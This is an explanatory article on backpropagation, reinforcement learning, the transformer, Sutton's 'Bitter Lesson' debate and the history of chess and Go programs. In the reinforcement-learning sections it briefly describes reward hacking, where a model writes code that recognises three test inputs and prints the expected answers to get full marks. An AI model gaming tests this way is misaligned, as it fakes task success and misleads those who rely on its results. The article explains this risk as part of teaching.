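# General-purpose learning algorithms as the drivers of AI progress

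## How backpropagation, reinforcement learning and the transformer work

A general-purpose learning algorithm is a procedure that improves a computer system through data or experience and works in many fields with little change. Three such methods underlie most of the prominent AI systems of the past decade. Backpropagation calculates how each adjustable number in a neural network affects the network's error, so that training can correct all the numbers at once. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more likely when they have earned reward. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer is an architecture, meaning a fixed pattern of computation whose numbers are set by training. It is not itself a learning algorithm, since it learns through backpropagation, but it is included here because the same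 design works on so many kinds of data.

The older alternative is to write knowledge of a field into the system by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the strongest chess programs of 2016 scored positions with formulas for pawn structure and king safety that experts had refined over decades. Which approach does better, and how much compute (the amount of calculation) it needs, matters for forecasts of AI. If a method improves mainly through more compute and data, forecasters can extrapolate its progress, which they cannot do in the same way when each field needs its own new insight.

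All of this takes place inside neural networks, which are long formulas built from simple arithmetic. Each layer of a network multiplies its input numbers by parameters (or weights), adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's results are the network's output. A network with random parameters produces useless output, so it has to be trained, which means finding better parameters.

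### Backpropagation and gradient descent

The base model that Vaswani and colleagues trained has 65 million parameters. When a network of that size translates a sentence badly, any of them may have contributed to the error, and training requires working out whether to increase or decrease each one.

The first ingredient is a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. A slope of 12 means that a tiny increase in that parameter raises the loss by twelve times as much. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

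$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number that the people running the training must choose. Backpropagation computes the slopes.

A network with two parameters can illustrate backpropagation. Let the output be $\hat y = w_2 \cdot \max(0, w_1 x)$, with input $x = 2$, parameters $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 3$, and a target output of 1. The forward pass starts from the input and computes $w_1 x = 1$, then $\max(0, 1) = 1$, then $\hat y = 3 \cdot 1 = 3$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (3-1)^2 = 2$.

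The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies slopes along a path of dependent quantities. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is $3 - 1 = 2$. Since the output is $w_2$ times the hidden value 1, the slope for $w_2$ is $2 \times 1 = 2$. The slope for the hidden value itself is $2 \times w_2 = 6$. The max function has slope 1 wherever its input is positive, so the 6 passes through unchanged, and multiplying by $x$ gives the slope for $w_1$:

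$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (\hat y - 1)\cdot w_2 \cdot 1 \cdot x = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 12$$

A gradient step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves $w_1$ to 0.38 and $w_2$ to 2.98. The output falls from 3 to about 2.26 and the loss from 2 to about 0.80. A second step, with recomputed slopes, lowers the loss to about 0.33.

Too large a step can stop learning entirely. With $\eta = 0.1$, the same gradient would push $w_1$ to −0.7. The max function would then return 0, so the output would be 0 and the loss would fall to 0.5. Both slopes would also be exactly zero, so further steps would change nothing, even though other parameters, such as $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, give zero loss.

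A simpler way to estimate a slope is to nudge $w_1$ to 0.501 and run the network again. The loss rises by about 0.012, which gives a slope of about 12. But this method needs an extra run for every parameter. At a tenth of a second per run, a single training step for a network with 65 million parameters would take about 75 days. The backward pass avoids this by reusing intermediate slopes. In the example, both parameters needed the slope of the loss at the output, and the backward pass computed it once. In a deep network, every layer passes one set of slopes to the layer before it.

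The backward method computes the whole gradient with at most a small constant times the computation needed for the function itself, however many inputs the function has. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, put the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. When they timed a formula from physics with 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as the formula itself and the nudging method took 28.63 times as long. The backward method uses more memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass and the computer has to store them or compute them again.

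Early demonstrations of backpropagation were tiny, but they showed that networks could learn features that people had previously designed by hand. In perceptrons, an older kind of network, people fixed the "feature analysers" between input and output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used gradient descent to set these hidden units instead. One of their networks learned to tell whether a row of on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, using two hidden units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. Another stored two family trees, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Margaret". After training on 100 of the facts, it got the other four right. Its hidden units encoded each person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which was explicit in the input. The network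 also made use of the fact that the two trees had the same shape.

The experiments showed that one "general purpose and relatively simple procedure" could find useful features in two unrelated tasks. They gave little evidence of generalisation, because only four facts were held out for testing, and a skilled programmer could have written a program for either task in an afternoon. Rumelhart and colleagues also acknowledged that gradient descent might get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error. In their experience, this rarely happened except in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections gave gradient descent a path around the minimum.

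*Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986) made backpropagation famous, but others had described the algorithm earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, presented it in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and Griewank reports that there was little response until the late 1980s. Paul Werbos described the method more formally in his 1974 dissertation, and the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits his 1981 paper with its first efficient application to neural networks. David Parker and Yann Le Cun each found variants independently in the 1980s.

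Backpropagation is general because it does not depend on what the numbers represent. Baydin and colleagues stress that it can also differentiate ordinary programs with loops and branches, since any run of a program is a sequence of elementary operations whose derivatives are known. Its main assumption is that the objective is differentiable, so that small changes in the parameters produce small, computable changes in the loss. A kink like the one in $\max(0,\cdot)$ causes no problems in practice, but backpropagation cannot differentiate through a discrete choice. If a network picks a chess move and later loses the game, the result has no derivative with respect to that move.

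### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning deals with situations in which nobody can supply the right answer but something can score the outcome. The standard set-up has a state $s$, an action $a$ and a reward. In a board game, the state is the position, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The reward may arrive only at the end. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its parameters, $\theta$, are now usually those of a neural network. The aim is to raise the expected total reward, $J$.

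The value function $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward if the system keeps following its policy. It measures how good a state is, while the policy determines which action to take there.

One family of methods changes the policy directly by following the gradient of $J$. The formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

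where $R$ is the reward that followed the action and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many tries. In words: try an action, and if the result beat the baseline, change the parameters so as to make that action more probable; if it fell short, make it less probable.

For a single decision, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is $\sum_a R(a) \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, this sum equals the average of $R(a) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$ over actions drawn from the policy, which sampling can estimate. The estimate requires differentiating the policy but not the reward, so the reward can be a checkmate, a passing grade or the output of a non-differentiable program.

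For example, a system with a single parameter $\theta$ chooses action A with probability $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action B otherwise. At first $\theta = 0$, so $\pi(A) = 0.5$. The system tries A and receives a reward of 1. The baseline is 0.5, the step size is 1, and the slope of $\log \pi(A)$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - \pi(A) = 0.5$. The update therefore increases $\theta$ by $1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which raises the probability of A to about 0.56.

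Suppose the system had tried B instead and received nothing. The slope of $\log \pi(B)$ is −0.5 and the reward is 0.5 below the baseline, so the two minus signs cancel and $\theta$ again moves to 0.25. Without the baseline, trying A would have moved $\theta$ by 0.5 and trying B would not have moved it at all. The average is still 0.25, but the individual updates vary more. In general, the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own actions is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of learning unchanged while reducing noise. Noise is the method's main practical difficulty on long tasks with thousands of decisions.

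A learned value function makes a good baseline because it estimates the expected reward separately for each state. Temporal-difference learning, the classic way to train one, shifts the estimate for a state toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. For example, if a game position has an estimated value of 0.5 and the next has 0.8, with no reward in between, a step size of 0.1 moves the first estimate to 0.53. Learning can therefore proceed before the game ends.

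In two-player games, a system can learn through self-play. It plays both sides, so it produces its own training data and always faces an opponent of its own strength. The rules of the game determine who won, the update makes the winning choices more likely, and the improved system plays the next round. AlphaZero, the chess, shogi and Go program of Silver and colleagues, learned this way, starting from random play and using a single network that outputs both a policy and a value.

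Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton gave reinforcement learning much of its modern form in the 1980s, drawing on the psychology of animal learning and on control theory. Sutton published the general account of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and Ronald Williams, the third author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the basic policy-gradient rule in 1992. Combining reinforcement learning with large neural networks took longer. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), game programmers widely regarded the networks as too slow and inaccurate until 2013, when faster graphics processors let a simple network learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

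Reinforcement learning is general because it requires little from a task beyond a reward and a way to try things many times. A chess simulator costs almost nothing to run and never breaks, but trials in a hospital or on a factory floor are expensive and can do damage. The reward also has to match what people intend, because the update strengthens whatever scored well, including unintended ways of scoring. The system must also sometimes take the rewarded action for the update to reinforce it. If that action has a probability of one in a billion, the system will almost never try it, and the gradient will stay at or near zero.

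### The transformer

Backpropagation and reinforcement learning do not specify the network's architecture. Designing one for language is difficult because words that are far apart can depend on each other. In "the keys that I left in the car are gone", the verb "are" depends on "keys", seven words earlier.

Until 2017 the usual way to process text was a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The summary after word 50 depends on the summary after word 49, and so on back to the start. Information about an early word can therefore be lost in the steps before it is needed. Even a computer with thousands of processors cannot begin word 50 until it has finished word 49. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the backward pass must also go one step at a time, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

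Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent chain and kept attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had mostly used as an add-on to recurrent networks. The text first goes through a tokeniser, which cuts it into words or pieces of words called tokens. Their English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, each with its own learned vector of 512 numbers.

Three learned matrices then turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The names come from looking things up. In an ordinary dictionary a query matches one key exactly and returns the value stored there. Attention is a soft version, in which the query matches every key to some degree and the result is a blend of all the values in proportion to the match. If the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the whole operation is

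$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains one score for each pair of tokens, computed by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding the products. The number $d_k$ is the length of the keys. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising $e$ to each score and dividing the results by their total.

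Suppose we calculate attention for "car" in the three tokens "the red car". The keys have length 4, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query of "car" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The query values are invented; in a real network, training sets them.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| red | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
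| car | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The output for "car" is the weighted sum of the values, about (6.74, 2.54). If the first number stood for redness and the second for being a vehicle, the vector for "car" would now encode that this car is red. The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, though Vaswani and colleagues found individual attention patterns that seemed to link a pronoun to the noun it refers to.

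Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help backpropagation. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. Scores grow with the length of the keys, so without the division, long keys would make softmax put nearly all its weight on one token. The slopes of softmax are then close to zero, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would stall learning.

The original transformer runs eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, because a single head averages different relations together. With only one head and the same total amount of computation, its translation score fell from 25.8 to 24.9 on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately, using the same $\max(0,\cdot)$ function as in the two-parameter example. Attention and this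 network each add their result to their input instead of replacing it. The model uses six such layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation.

The weighted sum in attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so attention alone would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. The transformer therefore adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of many different lengths. They also tried letting the network learn the vectors, and the translation scores were nearly identical (25.7 BLEU for learned vectors, 25.8 for the waves).

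When the network has to produce text, a mask keeps it from using the words it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. In the example, "red" could draw on "the" and itself, but not on "car".

The mask also explains much of the transformer's speed in training. Because the whole text is already available, one pass through the network yields predictions at every position at once, and each prediction counts toward the loss. The scores for all pairs of tokens come from one large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently. The number of sequential steps within a layer stays constant however long the text is, and information travels between any two tokens in a single step. When writing new text, a transformer still produces one token at a time, a limitation that Vaswani and colleagues said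 they hoped to change.

Attention compares every token with every other, so the work in an attention layer grows with the square of the text length $n$. It scales as $n^2 d$ for vectors of length $d$, against $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. With vectors of length 512, attention needs less calculation than the recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 words, but roughly 200 times as much for a text of 100,000 tokens. This quadratic growth has motivated many proposed successors.

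Vaswani and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the transformer, which they had designed for translation, would generalise to parsing, the task of labelling the grammatical structure of a sentence. They trained a four-layer transformer on about 40,000 sentences and adjusted only a few settings. It scored 91.3 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, compared with 90.4 for the established Berkeley parser and 91.7 for a recurrent network designed around grammatical trees. With some 17 million additional sentences, which existing parsers had labelled, the transformer's score rose to 92.7, still slightly below the 93.3 of the best version of the tree-based network.

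The transformer makes few assumptions about the kind of data it learns from. Every learner needs some inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Recurrent networks favour recent words, and the convolutional networks used in image recognition favour neighbouring pixels. A transformer starts with almost no preference about which tokens should matter to which and has to learn this from examples, which tends to take a lot of data. Its one firm requirement is that the data can be divided into tokens. This is easy for text, for chains of amino acids, and for images, which the Vision Transformer divides into small squares. People still decide how to divide the data, and their choice can affect the results.

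### All three together in a language model

A current large language model uses all three methods. The network is a transformer, usually only the decoder, which has a mask that hides later tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "the red car" and the network gave "car" a probability of 0.2 after "the red", the loss is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, and an optimiser, a refined form of gradient descent, uses it to adjust the network's weights. The process repeats for each batch of text.

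Pretraining needs no labels, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. The 2017 translation system learned from 4.5 million pairs of sentences, which people had to translate first. Pretraining, by contrast, can use nearly anything people have written. To predict the next token well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, the conventions of programming languages and much else.

A transformer trained to predict the next token learns to continue text, which is not the same as answering questions correctly. So developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the policy is the network itself, which already outputs a probability for every possible next token. For open-ended requests, the reward typically comes from a second network, which developers have trained on people's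 judgements of which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of test cases or a comparison with the known result.

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and four of them are right. The average reward is 0.25, which can serve as the baseline. Training then raises the probability of each token in a correct solution with weight 0.75, and lowers the probability of each token in a wrong one with weight 0.25. Backpropagation works out how to change the transformer's parameters to do this, as it did in pretraining. The two stages use almost the same gradient, since both change the log-probability of a token. In pretraining the token comes from a human author and its weight is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the model writes the token itself and the weight depends on how the whole answer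 turned out. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model beyond imitation, to solutions that don't appear in its training text.

It also explains why pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. A random network with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens would produce one particular ten-token answer to a mathematics problem about once in $5 \times 10^{45}$ attempts, so it would in practice never receive a reward to learn from. Pretraining makes the model good enough that some of its 16 attempts succeed. Self-play in chess can start from random play because even two players moving at random eventually finish a game, which the rules then score.

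In reinforcement learning, the reward determines what the model becomes good at, and people still write the reward. If the tests for a programming task check only three inputs, a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected answers gets full marks, and the update makes the model more likely to write such programs.

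## The claim that general methods win, and how to test it

Every system built with these methods still depends on people to choose the network, gather the data and write the reward. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much knowledge of the problem they should also build in. The best-known contribution to this debate is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods exploiting growing compute had proved the most effective over 70 years of AI research, by a large margin. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers wanted to succeed by using their own understanding of the problem.

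### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of compute, which had fallen exponentially for decades. Yet researchers tend to work as if the amount they have were fixed. If compute is fixed, adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But if compute per dollar doubles every two years, the same money buys nearly three times as much calculation after a three-year project, and 32 times as much after ten years.

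Built-in knowledge of a field therefore helps at first. Sutton claims that, historically, the gains then level off and the knowledge starts to hinder further progress. Writing rules takes time away from methods that scale, and the rules complicate the program in ways that make extra compute harder to use. For example, a grammar of 5,000 hand-written rules finishes sooner on a computer that is a thousand times faster, but it does not become more accurate.

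Sutton named search and learning as two classes of method that can use almost any amount of compute. Search examines many candidate moves, programs or answers before choosing one, so a faster computer can examine more of them. Learning can use extra compute to train on more data or, in self-play, to produce more data.

His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that in each field, researchers first tried to encode human understanding and later lost to systems that relied on search, learning or both. He chose these four examples himself and discussed no field in which expert knowledge had kept its lead. The essay therefore describes a pattern and a plausible mechanism, but gives no estimate of how often the pattern holds.

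Sutton allowed for some built-in structure. He wanted researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and he accepted that knowledge and compute need not conflict in principle. He also approved of the image networks of 2019, which he described as using only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. This assumption is a symmetry, and elsewhere in the essay Sutton listed symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. He gave no rule for deciding how much structure is too much.

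### Two readings and a forecast

Rogers (2026), in the blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two ways researchers have read Sutton's essay. The "soft" reading is that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard view. Even the soft reading does not fit every success neatly. In a 2025 interview, Sutton left open whether language models, which absorb so much human writing, are an example of his lesson.

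The hard reading is difficult to defend. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but argues that it can't explain recent progress by itself or tell researchers what to try next. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) gives examples. With the compute of 2020, nobody could get a plain layered network of the 1990s to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Simple recurrent networks stayed far behind transformers at modelling language, even with much more compute and data. Newer designs needed less and less compute to match AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in image recognition in 2012. These examples show that people's inventions mattered, but they are weaker evidence against the soft reading, because the transformer contains little knowledge specific to language, and Vaswani and colleagues moved it from translation to parsing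 with few changes.

Neither reading is enough for a forecast. Someone who accepts the hard reading can extrapolate compute and data and expect the results to follow. Someone who accepts only the soft reading can expect general methods to overtake specialised ones in fields where they still trail, provided that compute keeps growing and the field offers enough data or feedback. But they still can't say when. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, complained in rough notes that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. He guessed that AlphaZero's methods, run on 1997 computers, would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion that year. If so, a team that wanted to win in 1997 would have been right to ignore Sutton's lesson.

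A method that needs less knowledge of a field can still produce a system specialised for that field. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's claim but argues that a system for predicting protein structures still benefits from concentrating on proteins, even if its builders need to know less and less about them. The success of a narrow system built with a general method is therefore still evidence for the general method.

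### The first objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days after Sutton's essay appeared. His *A Better Lesson* (2019) argued that successful systems still relied on human design, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks with the built-in assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that learning this from data would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. People also chose the rest of the architecture and the training procedure, and they collected and labelled the examples.

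One of Brooks's examples was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. The network had no such ability built in and had not learned it from tens of millions of training images. Brooks argued that fixing this with a bigger training set would put the human knowledge into the labels, and he called it "sleight of hand" to then claim that nobody had built it in. He also objected that few organisations could afford to train the largest networks, and that some chip designers were reporting that the time for compute on a chip to double had stretched from one year to twenty. He wanted researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity.

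Nielsen's prediction about convolution has not held up well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Nielsen also expected Moore's law to fade, but guessed that compute per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the following few decades, partly through specialised chips.

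The point about labels is harder to answer, although labels and rules contain different kinds of knowledge. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a stop sign, but few people could write down how they recognise one. Sutton objected to "building in how we think we think", which labels do not do, and the same training algorithm accepts labels for stop signs and for tumours. But labelling takes a great deal of work, so Brooks is right that a comparison that leaves it out makes the general method look better than it is.

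Brooks returned to the argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), noting that speech recognisers typically receive sound that engineers' formulas have already split into frequency bands, image networks start with convolution, and language models receive text that a separate program has cut into tokens. He also acknowledged that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical in speech and images, where it meant dropping explicit models of speech sounds and of shapes and shading. He and Sutton therefore agree about much of the history but disagree about whether the structure that remained is a minor leftover or necessary for success.

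Nielsen objected that some of Sutton's winners were hybrids of general methods and human knowledge. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which experts had derived from games that its predecessors lost. Nielsen also objected to the choice of examples. Mathematicians' better algorithms have improved the factoring of large whole numbers far more than faster chips have. He argued that excluding such problems because they are not "AI" comes close to defining AI as whatever human understanding handles badly.

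His notes also quote Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, who reported that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particles and forces on a grid of points, were nearly hopeless for standard deep learning and became workable once people built in the symmetries. He suspected that a network without them might need exponentially more data and compute. This could happen because, in many of these theories, a setting at every grid point can change without altering the physics. With only 10 points and 36 possible settings at each, $36^{10}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, combinations describe the same physical situation. A network with the symmetry built in treats them as one case, while any other network has to learn from examples that these combinations are equivalent.

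Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agreed with Cranmer and named protein folding as another field that had advanced by combining machine learning with such knowledge. He suggested that the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This is a useful limit on Sutton's claim, because an exact symmetry takes only a few lines to write down and, unlike a chess expert's rule of thumb, rules out wrong answers without ruling out any right ones. There is some evidence that networks can learn symmetries anyway. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite work in which transformers without hard constraints ended up respecting symmetries better than models that had them built in. Experiments are needed to show how far this extends, particularly when data is scarce.

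### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

People sometimes defend specialised systems with the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose each of five inputs has the label 0 or 1. A learner has seen that the first three labels are 0, 1, 0 and must predict the last two, for which there are four possibilities. One learner assumes that the alternation will continue and predicts 1, 0. Another assumes the opposite and predicts 0, 1.

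| True labels of inputs 4 and 5 | Correct guesses, alternating learner | Correct guesses, opposite learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Both learners are right half the time, as any other learner would be, because each unseen input has the label 0 in exactly half of the remaining possibilities. David Wolpert published the general result in 1996 that every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels.

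So a learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others, and it owes its success to its inductive bias. That bias cannot originally come from past experience. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to a learner that uses old problems to choose its assumptions for new ones. If every combination of problems is equally likely, the old ones give no information about the next.

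The theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and nearly all of these look like random noise, so it does not show that each field needs its own bias. A labelling with a pattern can be produced by a short program, such as "repeat 01 half a million times". The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Among long strings of zeros and ones, at most 1 in 512 can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world data, whatever the field, is overwhelmingly of this rare compressible kind. If so, a general preference for simple solutions could help with language, images and airline schedules alike.

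Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation, so the networks' built-in assumptions about vision were wrong for this data. The networks still predicted new cases well, and the simplicity of their solutions was enough to account for almost all of that performance. The researchers also had language models with random, untrained parameters generate sequences of ten binary symbols, and simple repeating sequences came up exponentially more often than complex ones. These results show that a bias toward simplicity can be useful in unrelated fields, but not that it works as well as a specialised bias on the same amount of data.

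Theory offers a limit on how much a specialised bias can gain. Imagine a predictor that averages the forecasts of every possible program and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter programs count for more. This is Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. For any data $x$, its total loss exceeds that of a particular program $p$ by at most the length of that program:

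$$L_{\text{mixture}}(x) - L_p(x) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{2^{-\ell}} = \ell$$

The loss here is the pretraining loss of language models, measured in bits. If a specialised predictor takes 10,000 bits to write down, it can beat the general one by at most 10,000 bits in total. That advantage could be enormous on 10,000 bits of data, but on a billion bits it is at most 0.00001 bits of loss per bit of data. This resembles Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps early and matters less later. But the comparison leaves out the computation each predictor needs, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that present AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

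### Four places to look for structure

The useful questions about a winning system are what people supplied and whether they would have to replace it in another field. Asking whether the system contained any human input is uninformative, because every learner has some bias. Human input can enter in four places.

| Place | What people can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A pattern of computation that suits one kind of data | Convolution, which reuses one filter across an image |
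| Training data | Chosen examples, labels and corrections | Sentences with grammatical labels |
| Reward or environment | A definition of success and a world in which to try things | The rules of chess and the result of a game |
| Code around the model | Prompts, tools, search and rules for choosing an answer | A program that collects many answers and keeps those that pass a test |

Some of these inputs define the task, and others give advice on how to do it. The rule that checkmate wins is part of chess, so any chess program needs it. A bonus for keeping the king behind its pawns is an expert's opinion about how to win. Both take work to supply, but Sutton warned only against the expert's advice.

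For each contest below, we report which system won, how much compute each side used, and where human-designed structure remained. A general method may win only by using a thousand times as much compute as its rival. That would be consistent with Sutton's claim, which is about what happens as compute grows, but it would matter a great deal to anyone with a fixed budget. Results at several levels of compute are therefore more informative than a single match. The claim would be weaker if a specialised system kept its lead as both sides got more compute, or if the general system won only after people had added knowledge of the field somewhere else.

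Board games, speech and images are a weak test of Sutton's claim because they are his own examples. Programming and mathematics contests, the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, proteins, weather and robots are harder tests, and Rezende had cited protein folding against the claim. All of these contests have some measure of success, which limits what they can prove. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, a newsletter from the weeks after Sutton's essay, discussed a reply by Katherine Bailey that centred on this point. In speech recognition the score largely matches the goal, but with a goal as vague as "solving intelligence", a method can raise its score without getting closer to the goal.

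The transformer's parsing test is an example of how to apply the questions. The tree-based network still scored slightly higher than the transformer. The transformer had no grammar built into its architecture, but it was trained on sentences whose grammar people or existing parsers had already labelled, so much of its grammatical information came from the training data.

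## Chess and Go

Programs that learn by self-play overtook hand-written programs in both Go and chess. The leading specialised chess program then adopted learning, training on data from the general program, and has won every championship season since mid-2020.

### Deep Blue and hand-written chess

Plaat traces the classic design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. An evaluation function gives each position a score, and a search procedure looks ahead for the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Suppose White can play move A, and Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and +5 to White. Black will choose the reply that leaves +3, so A is worth +3. Programmers call this rule minimax.

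A program can skip many positions without changing the answer. If White already has a move worth more than −1, and Black's first reply to move B leads to −1, the program can reject B without examining Black's other replies, because B is worth at most −1. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, saves the most work when the program examines good moves first, so programmers wrote many rules for guessing which moves those are.

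Programmers also added riskier pruning methods, such as null-move pruning, in which the program checks what would happen if the side to move passed its turn. If that side would still be doing very well, the program stops searching that line, because a real move should be at least as good as passing. This fails in positions where every move does harm, so they wrote further rules to detect those positions.

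Deep Blue ran this design on 480 purpose-built chess chips and beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. Stockfish, the free program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), still used the same design. It scored a position by multiplying each hand-chosen feature, such as trapped pieces or a pair of bishops, by a weight and adding up the results.

### Go and AlphaGo

This design did badly in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers never found a good evaluation function. A stone's value depends on whether its group survives, which may only become clear dozens of moves later.

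Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, removed the need for an evaluation function. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and scores the position by the results. If White wins 600 of 1,000 such games, the position is worth 0.6 to White. The program then plays more of its games from the moves that have done best so far. Plaat recalls that this selective search upset researchers who were used to minimax, which tries every move in case a quiet one leads to a strong attack. Monte Carlo tree search skips some moves by design, but it worked much better in Go. Even so, Go programs stalled at the level of strong amateurs, and experts thought that a win against a top professional was at least ten years away.

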